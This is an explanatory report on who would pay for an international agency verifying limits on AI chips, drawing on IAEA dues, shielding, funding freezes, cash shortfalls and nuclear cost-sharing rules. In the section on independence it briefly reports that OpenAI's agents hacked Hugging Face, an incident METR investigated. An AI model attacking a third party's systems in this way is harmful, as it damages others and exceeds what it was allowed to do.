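# Paying for compute verification: assessed dues, operator fees and chip levies

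## What compute verification is and who could pay for it

Compute means computing power, and compute verification means checking that states and companies keep to agreed limits on making, holding or using advanced AI chips, the processors powerful enough for large-scale AI work. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and check the records kept there to make sure nobody has diverted material to weapons. A compute verification agency would do something similar for chips.

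No such agency exists, and governments are some way from creating one. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI systems and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The United States and China are discussing something smaller, a hotline for AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

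### What there is to inspect

Developers of large AI systems need data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, and chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, gives five grounds for checking compute: the most advanced AI needs it, large installations are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and very few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this concentration with the nuclear trade. Each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three, so an inspectorate for chip production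 would have few factories to visit.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty text that covers the whole chip supply chain. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to halt work toward AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Monitoring would begin in the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through the plants that test, package and assemble them. It would also cover key inputs to production, such as lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared data centre.

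Under the draft's low threshold for a declared site, any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a facility open to inspection. States would file a register of such clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Checks inside the data centre would be continuous, using some mix of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared computing jobs.

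Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere, which changes the amount of work involved. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Belfield expects governance to focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume, to be safe, that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. Watching ten companies would not cost the same as watching every half-million-dollar cluster, so a cost estimate means little without the threshold it is based on.

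### Three separate costs

"The cost of verification" can refer to three different bills.

One cost is running the international inspectorate, including salaries, travel, laboratories and secure data systems. In the MIRI draft, the inspectorate also tests AI models, leads research into better monitoring equipment and coordinates up to 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in any one country.

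National authorities have their own costs, which would not appear in the international agency's accounts. Much of this spending comes before a foreign inspector arrives. A government has to find and register the chips on its territory, and pass and enforce the necessary laws. Scher and colleagues would also have every member create or empower a domestic agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and punish banned research. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort as well, building on their intelligence services.

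The third bill arises at the inspected site. The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the site, has to make room for monitoring equipment, assign staff to escort inspectors and perhaps move chips to another building. It may also lose the use of its hardware. Under the MIRI draft, operators must switch chips off whenever the inspectorate cannot establish what the chips are doing. The inspectorate may also order slower connections between chips so that they can run existing AI models but not train new ones. For a large data centre, the lost output could well be worth more than the cameras cost, even though it is never invoiced.

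*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. This shifts spending from site equipment to inspectors' pay. At first, there may be little choice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology, concludes that the international proposals all depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governance requires, such as metering computation on the chip itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that robust on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. A new agency would probably start with many inspectors and little specialised equipment, and its spending on sites would grow as the equipment arrived.

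### Five ways to pay

| Way to pay | Who pays | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | Member states, compulsorily | A scale that the members agree |
| Voluntary contributions | States that choose to give more than their dues | The giver, often for a stated purpose |
| Costs left with operators | Whoever runs the inspected site | Whatever compliance costs at that site |
| Operator fee | An inspected or licensed company | The cost of overseeing that company |
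| Levy | The seller or buyer of a product, such as a chip | A rate applied to sales |

Official documents call dues "assessed contributions", and the IAEA calls voluntary money "extrabudgetary". Arrears are dues from earlier years that a state still has not paid.

Fees and levies are easy to confuse, since companies may end up paying both. A fee depends on how much work inspectors do, so a site that needs twice the attention should pay about twice as much. A levy depends on how many chips a company sells, so one that sells twice as many pays twice as much even if inspectors spend no more time on it. Leaving costs with operators keeps an expense out of the agency's budget but gives the agency no income.

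Interest in taxing AI to pay for its oversight is growing, mainly at national level. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists funding regulators as one of three strong reasons to tax the sector, and describes such a tax as a steady source of revenue. The proposals it discusses include a bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies and Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for an AI tax. It also warns that a carelessly designed tax would invite gaming or burden the wrong people. An international levy would be much harder to set up, because an international agency cannot tax companies itself, as a government can on its own territory. The agency would receive money only if states agreed to collect the levy and hand it over.

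### Five tests of a financing arrangement

A funding arrangement has to raise enough money for the work the agreement requires, and raise it steadily. If chips change hands during a gap in monitoring, someone has to find them again, so a generous budget the next year may not repair the damage from a year of half-funded inspection. The need for steady funding weakens the case for a chip levy, because chip sales can fall and the MIRI draft would let its governing council cap annual chip production, which would shrink the levy's base.

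The third test is independence from payers, meaning that no payer can punish the agency for an unwelcome finding by withholding money. A small example comes from 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that one such inquiry cost $400,000 in tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and that METR's ran on credits OpenAI had paid for. METR therefore needed something of value from the company it was investigating in order to do the work, though this is not evidence that it softened its findings.

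Capture, the fourth, happens more slowly and requires no threat. An inspector or regulator comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, perhaps because they select it, because it depends on their expertise, or because it hopes for another contract from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes this complaint about AI testing today, where safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they have selected. It proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. An agency could pass the test of independence and still fail this one. If it were funded entirely by states' dues, no chip company could cut its budget, but it might still recruit most of its engineers from those companies and see them return a few years later.

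Free-riding, the last test, means benefiting from verification while leaving others to pay for it. It is hard to avoid. For example, suppose verification costs 200 a year and each of ten states gains 60 from it. Together they gain 600, three times the cost, but a state that paid the whole bill would end up 140 worse off, so no state will act alone.

If all ten share the cost equally, each pays 20 and comes out 40 ahead. If one drops out, the other nine pay about 22 each and still come out ahead, so they have reason to continue, while the one that left gets its full 60 without paying. Each of the others therefore has the same incentive to leave. The scheme survives with as few as four payers, at 50 each. With three, each would owe about 67 for a gain of 60, so the scheme collapses.

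Compulsory dues are the standard answer, but they require a penalty for states that do not pay. The agency cannot withhold its main benefit from those states, because every state is safer once inspectors have established that nobody is breaking the limits. Sellers can, however, refuse to supply chips. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues propose a presumption against selling chips to any country outside their treaty. Both proposals make accepting the rules a condition of access, and negotiators could add payment of dues as another.

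The result also changes when some states have much more at stake than others. If the cost stays at 200 and the total gain at 600, but two states gain 210 each and the other eight gain 22.5 each, either of the two would come out 10 ahead even if it paid for everything. The states with the most at stake may then fund verification out of self-interest, even though the others free-ride. But the agency loses independence because its funding comes from only one or two treasuries.

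### An assumed budget of $200 million

This report assumes an agency budget of $200 million a year to convert shares and rates into sums of money. This is not an estimate of what compute verification would cost. A serious estimate would need a settled treaty first, because the threshold for inspection could be anywhere between 16 chips and many thousands.

The figure is about the same as the safeguards component of the IAEA's 2026 budget, which pays for the agency's inspections and accounting checks. That component is about €172 million, and the two sums are equal at roughly $1.16 to the euro. With that money and extra contributions from some members, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, who also quote the agency's own tally of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because establishing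 what a computer is calculating is a different job from checking that a sealed container is still sealed.

The $200 million would cover only the inspectorate. An equal split would be $20 million each for ten states or $100 million each for two.

### Who pays under the published proposals

Under Article III of Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of an Executive Council pay for the regular budget through assessed dues, on a scale the Council decides. At first the Council has two members, the United States and China. It also adopts the budget, and because it acts by consensus, either country can block one. The articles contain no specific rule on late payment.

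Of the five tests, the clause does well on sufficiency, because $100 million a year is a small sum for either government. It does badly on steadiness and independence. The two governments split the bill evenly, so the agency would lose half its income if either refused to pay, and they are also the two states whose conduct matters most. The draft's structure weakens that objection somewhat. The draft assumes that Washington and Beijing will trust their own verification efforts first, and it requires the common agency to pass both governments everything it learns, so both would still have their own findings if the agency ran short of money. A shortfall would hurt the other members more. They owe nothing toward the regular budget, which makes them free riders by design, but they have no guaranteed access to what American or Chinese intelligence finds out.

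This draft implies that each state would bear its own national costs, since it assigns the duties to the parties and provides no common fund for them. It lists cameras, sensors and on-chip controls for sites but does not specify who buys them. An appendix suggests that governments might compensate chip owners for moving hardware into monitored facilities, by buying it outright or by subsidising electricity. Large purchases would soon exceed the inspectorate's $200 million budget, which would buy 6,400 H100s at the draft's price of $500,000 for 16. Buying the chips in a data centre with 10,000 would cost about $312 million. The draft predicts that large data centres will remain in private hands, with monitoring fitted in place, so governments would mostly be buying from smaller owners.

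Belfield argues that complying with regulation would be a small part of the cost of developing a leading AI system, and he expects the training runs for such systems to cost billions and later tens of billions of dollars. The whole assumed budget of $200 million would be 2% of the cost of one $10 billion run, so the industry could afford to pay, although this doesn't show that it is obliged to. His argument concerns domestic rules, under which companies submit risk assessments and open their data centres to auditors. His introduction also describes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would spread the benefits of AI and monitor compliance, but it gives no budget for the agency.

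The two technical studies of 2025 discuss money mainly as investment in equipment. Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative write that some agreements would need "major investments" in verification infrastructure. One scheme in their abstract requires special-purpose hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, verified by all sides, where sensitive checks can run without exposing secrets. They do not say in the abstract who would pay for either. An operator could be required to buy the hardware for its own site. The cost of the shared data centre is harder to pass on to an operator because the centre's value depends on no single party controlling it, which suggests joint funding by states.

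Baker and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, describe six layers of checks. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and need relatively little preparation. They suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA (the US defence research agency) could fund the missing research. Such funders might well pay to invent a sensor, but running an inspectorate for thirty years is a different kind of commitment. Baker and colleagues also note that owners may have to replace chips whose built-in security is too weak, an expense that would fall at the site and could be very large.

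The UN Scientific Advisory Board does not say who should pay. Its one cost estimate is for building verification into AI hardware. Optimistic experts think this could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it cannot be done. The estimate covers development, not an agency's annual expenses. The board also describes a scheme that looks cheaper, in which cloud companies confirm that a developer has notified the authorities before renting it large amounts of compute, much as airlines check passenger lists and banks check identities. The cloud companies would pay for these checks unless states agreed to reimburse them.

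## The IAEA: dues based on national income

The IAEA pays for nearly all its inspections out of assessed dues, which are based on national income. A country with fifty reactors owes the same as an equally rich country with none. A government therefore cannot cut its dues by resisting inspections, and the agency earns nothing by adding them. Basing dues on income also makes the agency depend heavily on its richest members, and the two largest payers, the United States and China, have begun paying late.

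### Why inspected states do not pay their own way

Article XIV of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, allows two ways of paying for safeguards. The main one is members' dues. The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, sets the scale of dues in line with UN principles, as Mayhew and Kirsten explain in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*.

The other is a charge on the states concerned. Before the Board of Governors, the agency's smaller governing body, divides up the bill, it must deduct amounts "recoverable under agreements regarding the application of safeguards", as reprinted in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette. The agency makes these agreements with the parties to a separate arrangement. If one country sold another a reactor, for example, and both asked the IAEA to check how the buyer used it, their agreement with the agency could require them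 to reimburse it. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) forecasts only €1.5 million from such reimbursements in 2026, less than 1% of the cost of safeguards.

It might have grown much larger after March 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force. The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which meant much more work for the agency. In April the Board set up a committee to advise on the inspection agreements, and in June it asked the committee to take up financing as soon as possible, as the IAEA recorded the following year. The committee finished both jobs by 10 March 1971.

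Charging the inspected states would have put the cost on countries that had renounced nuclear weapons, most of them poor. The states that kept their weapons did not have to accept the same inspections and would have paid little. Members instead chose general dues with a discount for poorer countries. A speaker at the United Nations in 1971 called financing a difficult problem and presented the discount as the solution. The Board endorsed the plan that April and intended to review it after 1975, according to the IAEA's *Assessment of Members' Contributions towards the Agency's Administrative Expenses* (1971). In October the General Conference adopted a resolution, IAEA (1971), that split the agency's administrative expenses into safeguards and everything else, which allowed the discount to apply to safeguards alone. The committee that sent the text to the Conference noted France's disapproval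 and the reservations of Italy and South Africa, according to the IAEA's papers.

The choice between the two methods would matter less for compute in that either would send much of the bill to the United States and China, which would receive most of the inspections and have the largest national incomes. But Taiwan, where TSMC is based, belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA, so a scale copied from either would charge it nothing.

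### The bill for 2026

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) divides the 2026 dues into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for all other work, such as nuclear safety, technical help for developing countries and administration. Members pay about 14% of the total in dollars, because the agency has some dollar costs. The document counts each dollar as one euro, so the total of €439.0 million is slightly higher than it would be at market exchange rates.

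Each member's share starts from its rate on the UN scale, which follows national income with allowances for poverty and debt. The IAEA then raises the share of the top payer, the United States, from the UN's 22% to 25%. The 21 members on the UN's lowest rate, 0.001%, keep that rate, and every other member pays a slightly smaller share than at the UN.

The IAEA calculates that reduction from its members' UN rates, which add up to 99.965%. Subtracting the American 22% and the 0.021% of the 21 lowest payers leaves 77.944% for all the others. IAEA rates must add up to exactly 100%, and subtracting the American 25% and the same 0.021% leaves 74.979%. The agency therefore multiplies the UN rate of each of the other countries by 74.979 ÷ 77.944, or 0.96196.

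A country with a UN rate of 1% has an IAEA base rate of 0.96196%. It pays that share of the €172.4 million for safeguards (€1.66 million) and of the €266.6 million for the agency's other work (€2.56 million), or about €4.22 million in total.

| UN rate | IAEA base rate | Safeguards | Other work | Total | Share of an assumed $200 million compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (United States) | 25% | €43.1 million | €66.6 million | €109.7 million | $50 million |
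| 1% | 0.96196% | €1.66 million | €2.56 million | €4.22 million | $1.92 million |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | €1,724 | €2,666 | €4,390 | $2,000 |

These sums are at base rates, before any discount for poorer members. The last column shows how a broad scale spreads the cost. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States would pay $100 million of the same budget if it split the bill evenly with China, compared with $50 million on the IAEA's scale.

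The dues pay for a fairly large inspectorate. The IAEA has about 800 inspectors and carries out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year, according to John Carlson and John Tilemann (a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general) in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Divided among those activities, the safeguards dues come to nearly €60,000 each, including the cost of the supporting laboratories, cameras and office analysis.

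### How shielding moves the cost

The discount that members agreed on in 1971 later became known as shielding. A shielded country pays only part of its base rate for safeguards, and the unshielded countries make up the difference in proportion to their own rates.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shielded countries' base rates added up to 20% and they paid half. They would cover 10% of the safeguards bill, leaving 90% to the unshielded countries, whose base rates add up to 80%. Each unshielded country would therefore pay 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, times its base rate. An unshielded country with a UN rate of 1% would owe €1.87 million for safeguards in 2026 instead of €1.66 million.

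The real transfer has become much smaller. In 2006 members began to phase out shielding, and Mayhew and Kirsten set out the timetable. Countries with a gross national product per person above 20% of the average had seven years to reach the full rate, those between 11% and 20% had twelve, those below 11% had seventeen, and the least developed had twenty-five.

The IAEA still lists 122 "shielded" members for 2026, but only the least developed countries among them get a discount, paying 88% of their base rate. Another 26 members pay the base rate, most of them because they joined after the phase-out began. The remaining 32 are unshielded and cover whatever is left. The seventeen-year group reached the full rate in 2024, so the last group should do so in about 2032.

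If the least developed members' base rates add up to 0.5%, which is also an assumption, their 12% discount shifts about €103,000 onto the 32 unshielded states. If those states together hold 80% of the scale, the country with a 1% UN rate pays about €1,200 more. A compute agency could afford this discount for its poorest members, and could use the IAEA's timetable to withdraw relief from the others as they grow richer.

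### Budgets that stay level

Since the 1980s, the members that pay the most have pressed for zero real growth, a budget that rises only with prices. Carlson and Tilemann trace the policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors that has coordinated its positions on UN budgets since the 1960s. The policy later tightened to zero nominal growth, under which the budget stays at the same number of euros and buys less as prices rise.

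The IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, first proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, which by the agency's own method required an increase of 3.8% a year. Members agreed to zero nominal growth instead. The IAEA puts the resulting shortfall at €51.0 million over the two years. With the proposed increases, the €442.1 million budget would have been €16.8 million higher in 2026 and €34.2 million higher in 2027. By 2027, the unchanged budget would buy about 7% less. The shortfall for safeguards alone that year is roughly €13 million.

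The agency had already lost purchasing power after inflation jumped in 2022. It needed 11.6% more in 2023 to keep up, but a special session of the General Conference approved 6.6%, according to Mayhew and Kirsten. Salaries and benefits take up 74% of the operating budget, so a long freeze eventually means fewer or lower-paid staff.

Large contributors nevertheless have a serious case for restraint, because each member has one vote in the General Conference regardless of what it pays. The 21 lowest payers together contribute about €92,000 and have 21 votes, while the United States contributes more than €100 million and has one. Most members would pay very little towards a bigger budget, and the few that would pay most of it want some limit on spending.

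Large contributors also cannot direct a general increase to the work they care about. Safeguards receive 39% of the dues, so if every programme grew in proportion, giving safeguards another €10 million would add about €25.5 million to the budget. Developing countries defend that balance, and in February 2026 their group at the agency, G-77 and China (2026), asked for a budget that reflects the equal importance of promoting nuclear technology, safety and safeguards. A government that mainly wants better inspections gets more for its money by holding the dues down and donating to safeguards separately.

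Large contributors can also point to long-term costs. The agency owes an estimated €409 million in health insurance for retired staff and has set nothing aside for it. Pressure from contributors also encourages managers to look for savings, though the €4.4 million the agency found for 2026 and 2027 is less than a tenth of what it lost to the freeze.

The case for restraining the budget is much weaker when members have created the work themselves. The IAEA is legally required to inspect the material covered by its safeguards agreements, and the amount of that material keeps rising. The EU (2026) made this point to the agency's budget committee in May and added that repeated zero nominal growth amounts to real cuts and cannot last. It then supported another frozen budget for 2027 for the sake of consensus. If even members who think the budget is too low support it, those who want the least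 spending will usually get their way.

An agency that only checked compute would avoid the conflict between inspection and development aid, but Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would face it because it would do both.

### What voluntary money pays for

The IAEA must pay for inspections from its regular budget. Mayhew and Kirsten note that voluntary contributions may fund other safeguards work, such as training and research on inspection technology. This rule is useful because it prevents a government from paying for an extra inspection of a rival, or cancelling one at home by withdrawing a contribution.

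Members have supported safeguards through national programmes since 1977, and there were 23 such programmes in 2023. When members give cash, they usually tie it to a particular activity, often one the agency has listed as a need.

The IAEA's plans rely on a good deal of donor money. Its budget uses "unfunded" for activities that dues do not cover and that it hopes donors will pay for. For nuclear verification in 2026, the budget lists €51.3 million of unfunded work and €172.4 million of funded work, so donors would have to supply 23% of the total. The agency depends on donors most for large investments such as equipment and computer systems, where dues provide €1.0 million and it seeks another €11.1 million. Across all its programmes, unfunded work rose from €149.5 million in 2023 to €187.6 million in 2026.

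Nuclear security, the work of helping countries protect nuclear material from thieves and saboteurs, has no rule like the one for inspections. In 2026, dues cover €7.3 million of the cost and donors are supposed to cover the other €43.0 million, or 85%. The arrangement dates from March 2002, when the agency considered two compulsory and two voluntary ways of paying for an expanded programme. It chose a voluntary fund with no suggested amount for each state. Some thought at the time that the work would eventually need predictable dues. Members have never agreed on them, and the EU was still complaining in May 2026 that nuclear security relied too much on donations.

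Compute verification could have the same problem if donors pay to develop its equipment. Unless the treaty sets a date to start paying for that equipment from regular dues, the agency could still be asking for donations twenty years later.

### Whether donors gain influence

Carlson and Tilemann argue that voluntary funding can weaken the IAEA's neutrality and give donors disproportionate influence over its priorities. They base this on how such funding works and don't name a case in which a donor changed what the agency did.

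The argument is convincing for priorities. A donor that ties its gift to one kind of camera or training course helps decide what inspectors will be able to do in five years. In nuclear security, where donors are expected to supply 85% of the money, they can shape most of the programme by choosing what to support. The needs lists limit this influence, but donors can still choose which items to fund.

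The evidence that donors influence findings is much weaker. A donor cannot pay for or cancel an inspection, and if all donations to safeguards stopped, the inspectors would keep their salaries, though they might have to work with older equipment.

Unpaid dues give a government more leverage, because dues pay the inspectors. Carlson and Tilemann make this point too, and call delayed payments by the largest contributors "bullying behaviour". Governments appear to think of the money this way. Bloomberg's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out of Money on US, China Standoff*, from September 2023, reported that countries have traditionally used the agency's budget to sway its decisions. China was then in dispute with the agency's Western members over Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the Chinese envoy said that the secretariat's independence must rest on the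 understanding and support of member states.

Two years later, the United States reportedly threatened to cut funding or leave if the General Conference passed a resolution against attacks on nuclear sites. The source, Al-Ahed News' *US Opposes IAEA Resolution on Nuclear Facility Protections*, needs caution because Al-Ahed is a partisan Lebanese outlet relaying news agencies. Even if the account is accurate, the threat concerned a vote among governments, not an inspector's report.

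The United States and China also pay the UN late. In July 2026 the United States owed it about $2 billion and China about $430 million, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). Their late payments to the IAEA are therefore probably not punishment for a particular finding. But the agency's director general still has to ask both governments for money while his inspectors report on matters they care about, and he cannot know in advance which report might delay the next payment.

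### Running out of cash

Dues are payable on 1 January or thirty days after the agency requests them, whichever is later. Bloomberg reported that the United States instead tends to pay in instalments, with much of the money arriving at the end of the year. The agency therefore has to pay salaries for months before it receives a large part of its income.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the last comparable crisis before 2023 was in the mid-1990s. Some members had lost confidence in the agency after its safeguards failed to detect Iraq's weapons programme before the Gulf War.

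In September 2023, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency would run out of money in a month and that he would be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Members owed more than €200 million, including €77 million from the United States and €60 million from China, and 44% of members were behind on their payments. Payments then arrived, and the IAEA described its cash position as sound throughout 2024.

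The relief lasted about a year. In November 2025 Grossi again reported a serious shortage of cash, and the EU (2025) replied that all its members had paid in full. The following May the EU (2026) put unpaid regular dues at €124.2 million and called the increase unprecedented. It described the sum as nearly a third of the 2025 dues, though it is 28% of the €439.0 million total. The equivalent figure at the end of 2021 was €81.2 million. The sum owed in September 2023 was larger than either, but it was counted partway through the year, when some members had not paid yet.

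By June 2026 the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid for the year, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). In September Carlson and Tilemann blamed the wealthiest members and said the United States and China were paying increasingly late. Those two countries account for 45% of the budget. Carlson and Tilemann put that share at roughly $250 million, but 45% of the 2026 dues is about $230 million at the $1.16 exchange rate used earlier for the assumed compute budget.

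The main remedy under discussion is a larger working capital fund, a reserve that covers expenses until dues arrive. The secretariat proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, which is about €37 million, or a month's spending. The EU agreed in May 2026, with the details left for talks in 2027.

That would help only with small delays. Suppose every other member paid in January, and the United States and China paid nothing until the end of December. The 55% of dues that had arrived would last until the second half of July, and a full reserve would extend that to the second half of August. To last the year, the agency would need a reserve of more than five months' spending, or close to €200 million. Because members finance the fund through advances, the countries that pay on time would in effect be lending money to cover for those that pay late.

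Mid-August passed without a shutdown. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reported that the General Conference opened on 14 September as planned. Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. According to Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency told its members in November that it was ready to return to Iran's other sites at short notice. Iran, not the budget, was keeping inspectors away from those sites.

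Inspections continued, but this does not show that the largest contributors had paid, and on 9 September Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as ongoing. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, wrote on 20 October that two international nonproliferation agencies faced limits on American funding, although the State Department had said that both directly served US security. By November missing American dues had also left the chemical weapons inspectorate short of money, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The IAEA ended the year with its inspectors still at work but no agreed reserve large enough to prevent the same crisis in 2027.

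### The two-year voting rule

The Statute's only penalty for non-payment is that a member more than two years behind can lose its vote (Article XIX). Mayhew and Kirsten explain that dues for 2026 still unpaid on 1 January 2027 count as one year in arrears, and as two years on 1 January 2028. The member risks losing its vote only after that.

A state could therefore miss two years of dues before facing a penalty. Two years of dues for the United States would be about €219 million at its base rate, half of the agency's total dues for one year. The agency would probably run out of cash long before the penalty applied.

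A government can cause trouble without coming close to losing its vote, by paying each year's dues in December, eleven months late. It even gains a little by waiting. At an assumed interest rate of 4% a year, holding back €110 million for eleven months earns about €4 million, and the agency has no power to charge interest on late dues.

Carlson and Tilemann say that the rule has so far been enough to deter prolonged default. This is plausible because the loss would extend to votes in the agency's governing bodies, and large contributors care about those votes. However, the rule was not designed to make members pay on time.

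The IAEA has a quicker way to encourage payment in its aid programme. Since 1997 it has considered whether countries pay their suggested share of the technical cooperation fund when it allocates projects and buys equipment for them. This works because the agency can withhold aid from a single country, but it cannot exclude a single country from the security that inspections provide.

A compute treaty could charge interest on late dues from the first month, which would remove the gain from paying late as long as the government also paid the interest. Making chip sales conditional on payment would work on most importing countries, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design many of the chips.

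## Nuclear operators and national authorities: costs outside the IAEA budget

The €172.4 million that members owe for safeguards in 2026 pays for the IAEA's part in inspections. Plant operators and national authorities do much of the work, and their spending does not appear in the IAEA's accounts. Operators weigh nuclear material and keep records of it, and national authorities check those records and report them to the agency.

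### The rule in paragraph 15

The rule for dividing the costs comes from *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for the inspection agreements that the NPT requires. Specialists call it by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's Board of Governors asked the director general to base his negotiations with each state on this text.

Paragraph 15 has two versions. In the version for IAEA members, the agency and the state each "bear the expense it incurs in implementing its responsibilities" under the agreement, with two exceptions. The agency reimburses the state, or a company on its territory, for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific agency request, but only if the agency agreed to do so in advance. The agency also pays for any additional measurements or samples its inspectors request, even without a prior agreement.

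States that have joined the NPT but not the IAEA owe no dues, so they must reimburse the agency in full for its safeguards expenses. A compute agency could similarly bill Taiwan, which ordinary dues would not cover, for inspecting TSMC's factories. This would give Taiwan a financial reason to want fewer inspections, a problem that dues avoid. China might also object to any agreement with Taiwan.

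Operators are not parties to these agreements. Paragraph 15 divides costs between the IAEA and the state, and each government decides how much of the state's share to pass on to operators. Governments also have to tell operators what they can claim back. Under *§ 75.46 Expenses*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells operators, through a licence condition or a letter, which extraordinary expenses the IAEA has agreed to reimburse.

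The European Union applies similar limits to its own nuclear inspections. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) lets an operator recover the cost of special services only if it has signed an agreement with the European Commission that defines those costs. The operator cannot claim for work done before the signature or make a profit.

Agreeing on costs in advance protects an inspectorate from unexpected bills, but the negotiation takes time. That matters more for chips than for a heavy container of spent fuel, because someone can move a server in an afternoon. A compute agency could avoid the delay by settling a price list with operators beforehand, so that an inspector could order a listed service immediately.

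### One inspection, step by step

Suppose a plant in an EU country makes uranium fuel for reactors. The European Commission sends its own inspectors there under the treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. In most other countries, a national authority would do the Commission's part of the work.

The operator starts to incur costs before the plant opens. It must send the Commission a preliminary description of the plant once it has settled the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. When the plant is running, the operator measures the material that enters and leaves, using methods that match the latest international standards. It records its instruments' errors and normally reports every stock change within 15 days of the end of the month. It must keep the records for as long as the material is on site and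 for at least five years afterwards.

From time to time the operator also measures everything it holds and compares the result with its books. Suppose it started with 10,000 kg of uranium, received 2,000 kg and shipped 1,900 kg. The books show 10,100 kg, but the operator measures 10,097 kg. The 3 kg difference is called material unaccounted for.

A small difference is normal, because no scale is exact and some uranium sticks to the inside of equipment. A 3 kg difference is no evidence of theft if the combined measurement error is 5 kg either way, but it needs an explanation if the error is only 1 kg. The model agreement therefore requires the IAEA to state both the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. Inspectors find it harder to reach a firm conclusion when an operator buys poor instruments, which is one reason the Commission sets standards for equipment it doesn't pay for.

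The Commission checks the operator's reports and passes the necessary information to the IAEA. When IAEA inspectors visit, they compare the reports with the plant's records, count containers and measure some of them. They may take samples for laboratory analysis, and they check the seals and cameras left on earlier visits. The operator provides staff to escort the inspectors and move containers.

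| Cost | Who pays under paragraph 15 |
|---|---|
| The plant's own measurements, records and staff time | The state's side, usually the operator |
| National or Euratom officials | The state's side, through taxes or operator fees |
| IAEA inspectors | The IAEA |
| Seals and cameras that the IAEA supplies | The IAEA, sometimes with help from donors |
| Samples for the plant's own accounts | The state's side, usually the operator |
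| Additional samples or measurements that inspectors request | The IAEA |
| Site preparation, such as power and cabling | The state's side, unless the IAEA has agreed to reimburse it |

Paragraph 15 doesn't mention seals, cameras or cabling. The rows for these items follow from the general rule that each side pays for its own responsibilities, so the split at a particular site depends on who agreed to do what.

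### Who pays in the end

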